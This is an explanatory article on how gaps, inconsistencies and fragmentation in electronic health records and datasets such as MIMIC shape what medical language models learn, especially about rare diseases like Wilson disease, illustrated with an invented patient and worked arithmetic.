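# Missing conditions and inconsistent records in the clinical text used to train medical language models

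## How does a patient's illness become training text?

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. A medical language model is one that developers have trained or used on medical text or on sequences of coded medical events. Hospitals and researchers try these models on tasks such as summarising charts, forecasting readmissions and suggesting diagnoses. The examples of real patients that the models learn from come mostly from the electronic health record (EHR), which contains the coded fields and free-text notes that a care provider keeps on a patient. A clinical corpus is a collection of such text or codes assembled to train or test a model.

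*A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* points out that EHR technology developed around billing, scheduling and clinical record keeping. Nobody designed it to produce training text for language models. *Can decision support combat incompleteness and bias in routine primary care data?* reports that doctors in Britain also use records to show that they have met performance targets, which affect their pay.

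Clinical corpora have three recurring faults. Under-representation means a condition or group makes up a smaller share of the corpus than of the patients the model will serve, or has too few cases for the model to learn from. Documentation inconsistency means clinicians and hospitals record the same clinical fact in different words, codes, places or formats. Fragmentation means one patient's history is split among providers or systems that do not share records. An invented patient's case shows where each fault arises.

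### From symptom to diagnosis

Dana Marsh is 24 and lives in a small town. Her right hand has started to shake, and her speech slurs when she is tired. She has Wilson disease, a rare inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the liver and brain, but nobody knows that yet. For eight months she blames coffee and doesn't see a doctor, so those months don't appear in any record. If she had lived too far from a doctor or couldn't afford one, her whole illness would have gone unrecorded. Under-representation starts with people who are ill but never become patients.

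She first sees her family doctor. *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data Use* (Verheij, Curcin and colleagues, 2018) describes this as the usual first stop in many countries. The doctor types "tremor, ?anxiety" and refers her to a neurologist in the city. Two years earlier, the same practice had found slightly raised liver enzymes in her blood, but the city hospital uses a different record system, so that result isn't transferred. A liver problem and a movement problem in a young adult together suggest Wilson disease. Because her record is split between two databases, a problem called fragmentation, a corpus drawn only from the hospital's records will include the tremor but not the liver result.

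The neurologist's orders then determine what the record can contain. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, observe that staff cannot measure everything in every patient, and that the choice of tests depends heavily on the patient's condition and the hospital's procedures. A neurologist who suspects Wilson disease will order a test for ceruloplasmin, a copper-carrying blood protein, and have someone check for Kayser–Fleischer rings, brownish deposits at the edge of the cornea. A neurologist who does not suspect it will leave both fields blank. Such blanks are examples of informative missingness, in which the absence of data carries information because it depends on the patient's health or care.

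If the neurologist misses Wilson disease, the record will contain a complete, consistent case of "essential tremor" that was really caused by copper buildup. The corpus will then be missing a Wilson disease case and include a misleading case of essential tremor. Later cleaning is unlikely to catch the error because nothing in the text contradicts the diagnosis. Dana's neurologist does order the tests for Wilson disease.

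### The note and the code

A junior doctor writes up an admission: "24F p/w tremor, dysarthria. Gen: WD/WN. +KF rings, cerulo low. Likely WD, start chelation." The first "WD" means "well developed", a stock phrase from the physical examination, and the second means Wilson disease. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) attributes this style to doctors' lack of time, and contrasts a similar note with an exam question written in full sentences.

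A colleague at another hospital might have written "Wilson's", or the older name "hepatolenticular degeneration", or entered the diagnosis in a problem list and left it out of the note. This is a simple form of documentation inconsistency. A specialist would recognise the same disease in all three records, but a program that counts the phrase "Wilson disease" would miss it in each.

Some facts never enter the record. Albu and colleagues note that nurses and doctors often know a little more than they write down, from conversation or from knowing how the hospital works. Dana's eight-month delay and her reasons for it may well go unrecorded.

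*A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software* describes how billing codes are assigned in the United States. After the stay, a certified coder reads the record and assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which an algorithm then converts into a payment group. The American edition has a specific code for Wilson disease, E83.01. The World Health Organization's ICD-10 has only E83.0, disorders of copper metabolism, which also covers Menkes disease, so the same diagnosis is recorded less precisely where that edition is used. Both codes leave out the rings, the blood result and the doubt in the word "likely". If Dana's results had come back only after an outpatient visit, the coder might have had only a tremor to code.

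### Out of the hospital

Data engineers next copy the record from the hospital's working databases into a research warehouse. Albu and colleagues describe the usual result as a set of large tables, one each for persons, conditions, measurements, notes and so on. A common data model sets their layout in advance. Identifiers link the tables, but they can be inconsistent. The emergency department's software may list Dana under one number and the ward's under another. If nobody matches the two numbers, she appears as two patients, each with only part of her illness on record, which is fragmentation inside a single hospital. The databases also hold invented "test patients" for trying out new software, and these enter the corpus with the real patients unless an engineer filters them out.

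Some developers take only the notes from the data warehouse. Others arrange codes, test results and prescriptions by date and train a model on the sequence as if it were a sentence: tremor visit, low ceruloplasmin, E83.01, penicillamine. Stanford HAI's *Why Zero-Shot Clinical Predictions Are Risky* notes that such models have difficulty representing precise timing and the intricacies of hospital coding.

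Before researchers can share notes widely, someone has to remove the details that identify the patient. In the United States, one standard way to do this is the Safe Harbor method under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. The Network for Public Health Law's *De-Identification Reference* (2020) lists the details that must be removed, including names, places smaller than a state, and every part of a date except the year. The first three digits of a ZIP code may stay only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The US health department's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) explains in a separate question that the rule also applies to free text. After these removals, a note that read "Tremor since March, seen in Millbrook, transferred 4 November" would record only a tremor and a transfer in the same year.

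De-identification tools differ in what they put in place of the details they remove. In one set of intensive-care nursing notes, according to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), the curators substituted realistic false details. The curators of MIMIC-IV, a widely used research database from a Boston hospital, inserted a blank marker and kept no annotation. The team behind a Hebrew model, described in *Building Patient Journeys in Hebrew* (2025), inserted generic names to keep the text natural. Later processing can remove the blanks too. In *CURA* (2026), a study of risk prediction from MIMIC discharge summaries, the researchers deleted the long runs of underscores as clutter. Without the underscores, "records requested from ____" no longer shows that a hospital was named, which removes a hint that part of the patient's history is held elsewhere.

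If a detector mistakes the "Wilson" in Dana's diagnosis of Wilson disease for the common surname, it will delete the name of the disease. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a survey of de-identification by language model, criticizes evaluations for not checking for this kind of loss of clinical information.

Researchers then filter the notes, usually for a good reason, but filtering also removes useful information. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), a study of type 2 diabetes, excluded notes from after the diagnosis, because a model meant to predict a disease must not be given the answer. It also excluded notes shorter than 100 words, a rule that would discard the most important line in Dana's file: "Urine Cu back, high. WD confirmed. Pt called." *An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal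 Cancer* (2026) reports that researchers at UF Health, a Florida hospital system, left every note on the patients in their colorectal cancer study out of a pretraining corpus. This prevents the model from being tested on patients whose notes it was trained on, but it also leaves less text in the corpus about the disease the model is meant for.

### What a general chatbot reads

Hospital records are one of several sources of training text. *Merging Clinical Knowledge into Large Language Models for Medical Research and Applications* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also lists medical literature, transcripts of real consultations, books and websites. Wilson disease appears in most of these, in different forms. Journals carry reviews, guidelines and case reports, which describe cases that doctors thought worth publishing. The web has encyclopaedia entries, patients' associations and forum posts,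 some of them wrong. Most of this writing spells the disease out in full, and little of it resembles the junior doctor's note.

A general chatbot learns medicine mainly from public text of this kind. Jia and colleagues say that developers did not train the popular open-source models directly on EHR data. The main obstacle is access. Researchers must pass a credential check to get shared hospital notes such as MIMIC's, and restrictions still apply after download. *ClinStructor* (2025) ran every model locally and used none of OpenAI's, to comply with MIMIC's guidelines. Training on patient notes also carries a privacy risk, because language models can memorise and repeat passages, which could disclose a diagnosis. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) examines this risk.

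The companies' own statements are consistent with this but don't confirm it. The AI company Anthropic says that its web crawler does not access password-protected pages. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages from the company's own crawler, partners' data, users' conversations and synthetic text, but not hospital records. However, it describes the private datasets only as covering diverse domains. Dana could also paste her discharge letter into ChatGPT, and OpenAI may train on such conversations unless the user has opted out. EU law requires these summaries, but they are often vague. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* examined 80 of them and criticised many gaps. A general chatbot may therefore never have been trained on a hospital note, but outsiders can rarely confirm this.

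### Tokens, pretraining and fine-tuning

Whatever the source, software then cuts the text into tokens, which are chunks often a few characters long. "The" is typically one token, while "ceruloplasmin" may break into four or five that mean nothing alone. At about this stage, developers also remove repeated passages, which is called deduplication.

In pretraining, the model works through a very large corpus and at each position predicts the next token. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* (2025) gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___": early guesses are close to random, and they improve over millions of sentences as the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers. No human has to label anything, because the text supplies the right answer. (Some medical models, such as the one in *BioClinical ModernBERT* (2025), belong to a family that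 learns by filling in hidden words from both sides instead.)

Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* defines the loss at each position as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model is given Dana's note up to the word "Likely" and assigns the next token, "WD", a probability of 0.02, the loss at that point is 3.9, using natural logarithms. The loss would be 0.7 at a probability of 0.5 and zero at a probability of 1. The training software averages these losses over all the tokens in a batch and adjusts the model to lower the average.

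Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss, is easier to interpret than the loss itself. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Comparisons work best between models with the same tokeniser, because splitting the text differently changes the number of predictions in the average.

Loss and perplexity measure how well a model predicts the text, not whether the text is correct about the patient. If the neurologist had written "essential tremor", a model would have lowered its loss by predicting that diagnosis, whether or not the patient had it. Sha, Yu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *A roadmap for medical large language models* that next-token prediction does not guarantee factual consistency.

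Sha and colleagues write that most medical language models begin as general models, which developers then train further on medical text and fine-tune. Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a task with a smaller corpus, such as notes paired with the correct billing codes. Some hospitals include their own notes from the start of pretraining. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, pretrained a family of models on one New York health system's records and a much larger body of internet text, then fine-tuned them on tasks such as predicting readmission.

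### One average or many

The loss is an average over tokens, and most of those tokens come from text about common diseases. Some invented figures illustrate the effect on a rare disease.

| Test notes about | Tokens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 90,000 | 2.0 |
| Lupus | 9,900 | 2.5 |
| Wilson disease | 100 | 6.0 |
| All tokens pooled | 100,000 | 2.05 |
| Average of the three diseases | | 3.50 |

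The pooled score, 2.05, weights every token equally, so it is nearly the diabetes score, whereas the average over diseases weights every disease equally. If a developer halves the loss on Wilson disease from 6.0 to 3.0, the average over diseases drops from 3.5 to 2.5, but the pooled score drops by only 0.003, too little to notice. A model can therefore have an excellent perplexity and be close to useless on Dana's notes.

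The same choice arises with accuracy, and with groups of patients or hospitals instead of diseases. Jia and colleagues tested models on medical abbreviations and computed accuracy both overall and for each pairing of an abbreviation with its meaning. Stanford HAI proposes that developers of models for coded events report performance by how often the event occurs. *Large Language Models* mentions a stricter option, which is to judge a model by the group on which it performs worst.

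Averaging by group can also mislead, because it gives a disease with very little text the same weight as the others. A hundred tokens might be two short notes, perhaps both about Dana, and a score from two notes can vary widely by chance. In the table, that score makes up a third of the disease average. A per-disease score needs the number of patients beside it, and for many rare diseases that number will be too small to support any score.

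## Which conditions, patients and places are missing from the corpora?

Researchers who want to train a model on hospital notes, but have no direct access to them, depend on what hospitals have released. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to collect all of it for *Clinical Text Datasets for Medical Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*. They identified 192 clinical text datasets whose creators described them as public, and obtained 91 (47%). The datasets covered nine languages and 14 countries, but none came from Africa or Oceania, and a disproportionate share came from intensive care.

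A corpus that leaves out a region also underrepresents the conditions found mainly there. Malaria is a common reason for hospital admission in much of tropical Africa but rare in Boston, so a corpus without African hospitals will contain few cases of it, however many patients it covers. It will also lack notes by doctors who have to diagnose malaria with few laboratory tests available.

Wu and colleagues counted datasets rather than patients, so a set of 200 letters counts as much in their figures as a set of two million notes. They also looked only at datasets that someone had offered to share. Hospitals hold far more text than that, as is well documented in Germany.

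### German notes that stay in the hospital

Hahn (2025), in *Clinical document corpora*, surveyed the German-language medical corpora described since 2000 and found 32 distinct collections of real clinical documents. Of these, 27 were closed to anyone outside the hospital, and only two were available under a standard data use agreement. Bronco contains 200 discharge summaries of cancer patients, with the sentences shuffled to protect privacy, and Cardio:DE contains 500 cardiology letters. Together they provide 700 documents from two specialties, which is very little for a language with roughly 100 million native speakers.

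Researchers might be able to obtain three more collections: 300 letters from eye clinics, 720 written predictions about kidney transplant patients, and a large national corpus that was still being built. One of the closed corpora holds about 25 million documents, which its owners use to train a model in-house. German hospital text is therefore plentiful, but few people can train on it or check what it contains.

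Hahn attributes this mainly to privacy law. An American hospital can share notes once it has removed the details on the Safe Harbor list. European law has no such list and requires patients' explicit consent before outsiders use their data. German law allows the release of de-identified records only if re-identifying somebody would take "unreasonable efforts", but doesn't define the phrase. Hospital administrators worry about legal action, so they usually refuse to share records.

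Some German researchers have turned to American notes instead. One group machine-translated a large part of MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Boston database MIMIC, into 695 million tokens of German. Hahn cautions that American doctors write differently from German ones. The translated notes also still describe patients in a Boston intensive care unit, so a German model trained on them learns from those patients' illnesses.

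### One hospital in Boston

The records in MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a large academic hospital. Researchers who wanted access had to take a course on protecting research participants and sign a data use agreement, and approval took a week or more (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). Most hospitals offer outsiders nothing comparable, and MIMIC became the default dataset.

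*The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models* (Wornow, Xu and colleagues, 2023) covers 84 models published before March 2023. Of these, 50 worked on text and 34 on patients' medical histories, mostly as coded events. Among the text models, 23 were trained mainly on clinical notes, 24 on biomedical papers and three on general academic writing. Almost all the models trained on clinical notes used MIMIC-III. The models that seemed to perform best were instead trained on private hospital records, and their developers had not released them.

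Later reviews cover narrower groups of studies but show a similar pattern. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) covers 30 studies, of which 15 used a MIMIC dataset, 19 used American data and 26 worked in English. For models that predict outcomes from sequences of diagnosis codes, *Enhancing Patient Outcome Prediction Through Deep Learning With Sequential Diagnosis Codes* counts 125 training datasets, about two thirds of them American. MIMIC-III accounts for a quarter, a much smaller share than in the text models, probably because codes are easier to de-identify than notes and more institutions share them.

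American data is also less dominant in clinical AI as a whole. *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a review of 390 studies, attributes 32% of the models to China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, 22% to the European Union and 18% to the United States. But only 16% of the models reviewed used open data registries, so most of this geographic variety is probably in records that other researchers can't obtain.

Newer text models draw on more sources without gaining much hospital text. *BioClinical ModernBERT* was trained on 20 clinical datasets, whereas the earlier clinical models it was compared with took all their hospital notes from MIMIC. The 20 datasets total 2.8 billion tokens, while one of the earlier models had 1.7 billion from MIMIC-IV alone. The remaining 50.7 billion tokens in the new corpus came from published biomedical papers. A rare disease that no patient in the notes has may still be covered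 at length in the literature, but usually in papers written after the diagnosis was known.

Researchers still used MIMIC heavily in late 2026. *RSIMed* (2026) trained and tested its diagnostic models on MIMIC-IV admissions, and acknowledged that the models may reflect one American hospital's patients and habits. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) also relies mainly on MIMIC-IV, but adds intensive care records from many American hospitals and surgical records from Seoul. MIMIC-IV is also a source of test sets. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) used its cases to build a test of AI assistants for doctors. If a condition is missing from both the training set and the test set, the test score will not reveal the gap.

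Many evaluations use no real patient data. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) identified 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine, of which 1,048 used such data. Most of the others used simulated scenarios or exam-style questions.

### Who is in MIMIC

The two main versions of the MIMIC database differ in which patients they include. The MIMIC-IV figures below are for version 2.2 and come from *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023).

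| | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2001–2012 | 2008–2019 |
| Way in | Intensive care | Emergency department or intensive care |
| Patients | 38,597 aged 16 or over; 7,870 newborns | 180,733 admitted to the hospital, including 50,920 in intensive care |
| Age | Median 65.8 (adults) | Mean 58.8; in intensive care, 64.7 |
| Deaths in hospital | 11.5% of adult admissions | 2.1% of admissions; in intensive care, 11.6% |
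| Free text | Progress notes, discharge summaries, reports | Discharge summaries and radiology reports |

Diseases of the circulatory system were the most common main diagnosis in MIMIC-III, accounting for 36.6% of adult stays. Endocrine, nutritional, metabolic and immune disorders, the group that includes Wilson disease, accounted for 2.8%. The hospital's mix of intensive care units partly explains this. Two of its five adult units were for coronary care and recovery from heart surgery, and more than a third of adult patients were admitted through them. A hospital with a burns unit or a liver transplant unit would have produced a corpus with a different mix of diagnoses.

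Children are almost entirely absent. MIMIC-III includes newborns but no other patients under 16, and MIMIC-IV excludes anyone who was under 18 at their first visit. This is a serious gap for rare diseases, because about 70% of them first appear in childhood, according to *Decoding Rarity* (Carbonari, Veltri and Guzzi, 2024). *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026) describes a model pretrained on the records of 2.0 million patients at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, about six times as many as in the paper's MIMIC cohort. But half of those children had a recorded history of one day or less, so a model could learn less about how their illnesses developed than the number of patients suggests. Among the public datasets that Johnson and colleagues list alongside MIMIC-IV, the one devoted to children covers 12,881 patients at a hospital in Zhejiang, China.

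The choice of notes creates another gap. MIMIC-IV includes discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay, when they usually know what was wrong. The release leaves out the earlier notes, in which a doctor might have written "?anxiety" beside Dana Marsh's tremor. Training text drawn from these summaries therefore contains much more about diagnosed diseases than about the period when the diagnosis was uncertain.

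One hospital's patients can differ in age and race from those in another city. *Clinical decision support using pseudo-notes from multiple streams of EHR data* compares about 400,000 emergency visits in Boston, drawn from MIMIC, with 947,000 at UCLA's hospitals in Los Angeles. The median age was 56 in Boston and 42 in Los Angeles, where at least a quarter of the visits were by people aged 18 or under. MIMIC excludes minors, which explains some of the age difference. Asian patients made up 4.6% of the visits in Boston and 8.8% in Los Angeles, while Black patients made up 19.2% and 14.7%, respectively.

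Readers often can't make this comparison because developers don't publish the figures. In the review of 390 clinical AI studies, 84% gave no breakdown by ethnicity and 31% gave none by gender. Bednarczyk and colleagues found that only four of the 30 studies they reviewed reported any patient demographics.

### The arithmetic of rarity

Even a corpus that sampled the population at random would lack many diseases. If a disease affects a share *p* of people and the corpus covers *n* people, the expected number of cases is *n* × *p*. Each person has a 1 − *p* chance of not having the disease, so the chance that nobody in the corpus has it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

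The table applies this to 46,146 patients, about the size of MIMIC-III, and to 364,627 patients, the size of the current release of MIMIC-IV. *Swarm Learning And Clinical Data* puts MIMIC-III at about 46,000 patients, and *M3* gives the figure for MIMIC-IV.

| Disease affects 1 in | Expected cases in 46,146 | Chance of no case | Expected cases in 364,627 | Chance of no case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
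| 2,000 | 23 | Almost 0 | 182 | Almost 0 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 1% | 36 | Almost 0 |
| 30,000 | 1.5 | 21% | 12 | Almost 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.46 | 63% | 3.6 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.046 | 95% | 0.36 | 69% |

The European Union calls a disease rare if it affects fewer than 1 person in 2,000. A disease just under that limit would almost certainly appear in the smaller corpus, with about 23 patients. Wilson disease, at a commonly quoted 1 in 30,000, would have one or two patients on average and about a one-in-five chance of having none. Ultra-rare diseases affect fewer than 1 person in 100,000, and even the most common of them would be missing from about 63% of corpora this size.

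A single patient with a disease is also too few for a model to learn from. A disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people has a 99% chance of appearing in the smaller corpus, but only about a 2% chance of having ten or more patients there. Developers also have to hold some patients back for testing. If they set aside 10%, as in *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*, the test set has about 4,600 patients and a 63% chance of containing nobody with the disease, in which case the developers couldn't measure the model's performance on it.

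Carbonari and colleagues report that more than 7,000 rare diseases together affect between 3.5% and 5.9% of the world's population. A random sample of 46,146 people would include roughly 1,600 to 2,700 patients with a rare disease. If each has only one, at least about 4,300 of the 7,000 diseases have no patient in the corpus. A developer could truthfully report that the corpus includes more than a thousand people with rare diseases even though most of those diseases are missing from it.

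Larger datasets are more likely to include rare diseases. To have a 95% chance of including at least one case, a random sample needs about 3/*p* people, where *p* is the proportion of the population with the disease. That is 300,000 people for a disease affecting 1 in 100,000 and 3 million for one affecting 1 in a million. *FoMoH* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) compared models on more than 6 million patients from Columbia University's medical centre and MIMIC-IV. A random sample of that size would contain about six people with a one-in-a-million disease. But the median training dataset in the review of diagnosis-code models had only 29,256 patients, fewer than MIMIC-III.

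### Why intensive care is not a random draw

The table's figures hold only if everyone has the same chance of entering the corpus. In MIMIC-III, people entered because they were sick enough to need intensive care, and some diseases make that far more likely than others. A reader can correct for this by multiplying a disease's frequency in the population by how many times more likely its patients are to be admitted than the average person.

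A disease that affects 1 in 100,000 people has a 63% chance of not appearing in the corpus at all. If its patients are ten times as likely as other people to need intensive care, it will be as frequent in the corpus as a 1-in-10,000 disease, and that chance falls to 1%. If they are a tenth as likely, it rises to 95%. A rare disease that stops people breathing may therefore be easy to find in MIMIC, while a more common one that causes years of joint pain or a skin rash hardly appears, or is mentioned only in the history of someone admitted for another reason, such as a heart attack. Some diseases also appear more often because smaller hospitals send their difficult cases to this specialist hospital.

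Intensive care records also over-represent the most severe forms of a disease. Wilson disease can cause sudden liver failure, which would send a patient straight to intensive care, but Dana's tremor and slurred speech would not. A corpus might therefore contain several Wilson disease patients and still teach a model almost nothing about symptoms like hers, and counting cases per disease would not reveal this gap. MIMIC-IV is less selective because it also includes people who came through the emergency department, but it leaves out patients treated entirely in outpatient clinics.

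A corpus also lacks any disease that emerged after its records ended. MIMIC-III ends in 2012, so it has no patients with COVID-19, and a larger sample from the same years would have none either.

### Other ways to go missing

A corpus can't show how many ill people never saw a doctor, and it often gives little idea of who they are likely to be. Insurance is one clue in the United States, but the MIMIC-IV figures sort admissions only into Medicare, Medicaid and "other". The "other" group covers 53% of admissions and presumably mixes people who have good private insurance with people who have none.

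Other patients reach a hospital but leave with the wrong diagnosis or none. Carbonari and colleagues describe how people with rare diseases can wait several years and receive multiple misdiagnoses before getting the right one. Their example is hereditary transthyretin amyloidosis, in which a faulty protein builds up in the nerves and heart, and which doctors often mistake for ordinary heart failure or nerve damage. If a disease affects 1 in 50,000 people and doctors recognise half the cases, only 1 in 100,000 patients will have it correctly labelled in their records. By the arithmetic above, the chance of finding no correctly labelled case among 46,146 random patients rises from 40% to 63%.

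Privacy rules remove people because they are unusual. The curators of MIMIC-III shifted the birth dates of patients over 89, who now appear to be more than 300 years old, so nobody can use the data to tell how illness at 90 differs from illness at 100. MIMIC-IV's curators left out everyone listed as needing enhanced protection. Organisations that publish health statistics often withhold any count below a set minimum, which hides the conditions with the fewest patients. If only one person in a region has a certain disease, a note that names the disease comes close to identifying the patient. Consent rules make it harder to include people who arrive unconscious or confused, because they are harder to ask. The national German corpus that Hahn describes will include only patients who agreed to take part.

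A disease seen in the hospital can also be lost from the coded data because it has no code of its own. The international version of ICD-10, for example, puts Wilson disease and Menkes disease under the same code. Developers sometimes add to this problem. *A scoping review of self-supervised representation learning for clinical decision making* (Zheng, Bensahla and colleagues, 2025) covers 46 studies of models trained on coded records. In 15 of them, researchers kept only the first digits of each code so that the model had fewer different codes to handle. This would turn Dana's E83.01 into E83, disorders of mineral metabolism, a category that also includes low magnesium, which is common in hospital patients. Several other teams deleted rare medical terms during cleaning. There are sound statistical reasons to do so, since a model can learn little from a code that appears only twice, but it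 removes diseases that had survived every earlier stage.

Test sets exclude patients in a similar way. Du and colleagues built their test using only MIMIC-IV patients whose files were large enough and contained enough evidence to support the questions. The filter makes sense because a question that the record can't answer wouldn't test the model fairly. But it also leaves out patients with very thin records, including people who came once, had few tests and went home without an explanation.

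## How does the frequency of a condition in the corpus shape what a model says?

A model can also do badly on a disease that does appear in its corpus. Pretraining lowers the average loss over all tokens, so text about common diseases has far more influence on the model than text about rare ones.

At each position, training raises the score of the token that came next. The size of this push is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model had given that token. Suppose a training corpus has the same mix as the invented test notes above, with 90% of its tokens in notes about type 2 diabetes and 0.1% in notes about Wilson disease. The average loss of 2.0 on the diabetes notes corresponds to a p of about 0.14 and a push of about 0.86, while the loss of 6.0 on the Wilson notes corresponds to a push of almost 1. Each Wilson token gets a slightly larger push, but a batch of 1,000 tokens contains,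 on average, 900 diabetes tokens and one Wilson token. The pushes add up to about 780 for diabetes and 1 for Wilson disease. The model also uses many of the same internal numbers for both diseases, so later diabetes notes can undo part of what it learned from the Wilson note. Repeated text also counts each time it appears, so a passage that staff paste into fifty notes counts fifty times.

Real medical vocabulary is similarly skewed. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025), a study of how models match biomedical terms to their codes, reports that most biomedical terminologies follow Zipf's law, with a few terms occurring very often and most occurring rarely. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models as weak on rarely mentioned facts in both medicine and law.

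### Weak associations and wrong base rates

Too little text about a disease can cause two different failures. The model may not learn how strongly Kayser–Fleischer rings and low ceruloplasmin point to Wilson disease. Or it may learn those associations but use the wrong base rate, treating the disease as rarer than it is among the patients the model will serve.

A model can learn a wrong base rate simply by minimizing its training loss. Suppose the same description of a patient appears in many notes in the corpus, and a share q of those notes go on to name Wilson disease. If the model gives that continuation a probability p, its average loss at that point is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest when p equals q. A perfectly trained model would therefore predict Wilson disease with probability q, even if doctors had labelled half the real cases "essential tremor". More text in the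 same proportions would strengthen weak associations but would not correct the base rate.

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the error. The odds of a disease after an examination equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times more likely the findings are with that disease than with the alternative. Suppose a neurologist is deciding between Wilson disease and essential tremor, and the findings are 50 times more likely with Wilson disease. If the true odds of Wilson disease among such patients are 1 to 20, the new odds are 50 to 20, which is a probability of 71%. If a model instead starts from odds of 1 to 200 because those are the odds in its corpus, the same findings give new odds of 50 to 200, which is a probability of 20%.

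| | Strength of findings | Odds before | Odds after | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 to 1 | 1 to 20 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| Wrong base rate | 50 to 1 | 1 to 200 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Weak association | 5 to 1 | 1 to 20 | 1 to 4 | 20% |

Both failures produce the same 20% in this example, so one wrong answer isn't enough to tell which of them caused it, but further evidence might be. Suppose a second, independent test favours Wilson disease by 20 to 1. The model with the wrong base rate would rise to 83%, close to the correct 98%. If the model with weak associations treated the new result as only 2 to 1, it would reach just 33%. A developer who knows the true odds can correct a base rate by multiplying the model's odds by a constant, here 10, but correcting weak associations takes more or better text about the disease.

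A language model does not necessarily carry out this multiplication internally. The calculation describes what an ideal predictor of the corpus would answer.

The base rate a model learns can also be too high for the population it is used on. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of women without cancer. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. A model trained at a specialist clinic where 10% of women have cancer would estimate 47% instead, and would alarm many healthy women if a screening programme used it.

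### Rare diagnosis codes

*MERLIN-DDx* (2026) reports how well models predict diagnosis codes, grouped by how often each code appeared in training. The 153 most frequent codes made up 82.8% of all occurrences, while codes that appeared fewer than ten times, the rarest group, made up 2.1%. Predictions are scored with F1, which combines the share of true cases that the model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. Increasing model size from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) raised the score from 31.6 to 40.1 out of 100 on frequent codes and from 0.6 to 9.6 on rare codes.

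The larger models improved more on rare codes in relative terms, but their scores there remained very low. Part of the gap between frequent and rare codes comes from how F1 is calculated, since the score is lower for rarer diseases even when a model has learned them equally well. A classifier that finds 80% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of other patients scores about 87 if one patient in five has the condition, but about 14 if one in a thousand does, because false alarms then outnumber true cases. The rarity of a disease is also hard to separate from the amount of text about it, and *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, does not claim to separate them.

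### Hospital shorthand

Researchers can test this more directly with medical jargon, by counting how often a term appears in an open training corpus and then asking the model what it means. Jia and colleagues tested 147 meanings of 59 ambiguous acronyms from hospital notes. They counted the documents that contained both an acronym and its meaning, then had GPT-4o check a sample to see whether the acronym had that meaning, since "CA" near the word "cancer" may still stand for California. The estimated counts correlated with accuracy at 0.56 to 0.72, depending on the model, compared with 0.44 to 0.66 for the unchecked counts. The correlation could have other causes, such as common terms being easier to guess.

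The same researchers built MedLingo, a test of 100 pieces of jargon from MIMIC-IV discharge notes, each shown with too little context to reveal the answer. The smallest original LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 54%. The largest, with 65 billion, scored 71% after training on essentially the same text, so frequency alone doesn't determine what a model learns. LLaMA 3.3 scored 83% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model, scored 96%.

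How often hospital staff used a term correlated only weakly (0.15) with how often it appeared in public text. The table compares four terms in MIMIC-IV and in Dolma, an open corpus used to pretrain language models.

| Term | Meaning | Estimated documents in Dolma | Uses in MIMIC-IV discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVSS | Afebrile, vital signs stable | 12 | 10,766 |
| EOMI | Extraocular movements intact | 875 | 179,351 |
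| AFIB | Atrial fibrillation | 111,475 | 82,950 |
| GBM | Glioblastoma, a brain cancer | 204,479 | 1,824 |

Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed the question on AVSS, an abbreviation meaning that a patient has no fever and stable vital signs. The term is less common in public text than its use in clinical notes would suggest. Glioblastoma is far more common in public text than the notes would suggest, because researchers, charities and news sites often write about it.

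Further medical training helped some models on MedLingo but not others. MeLLaMA, a medical version of LLaMA 2, scored 84%, compared with 61% for its base model. However, its extra training text included MIMIC notes, the source of the test's jargon. The larger version of OpenBioLLM, built on LLaMA 3, scored 80%, compared with 83% for its base model.

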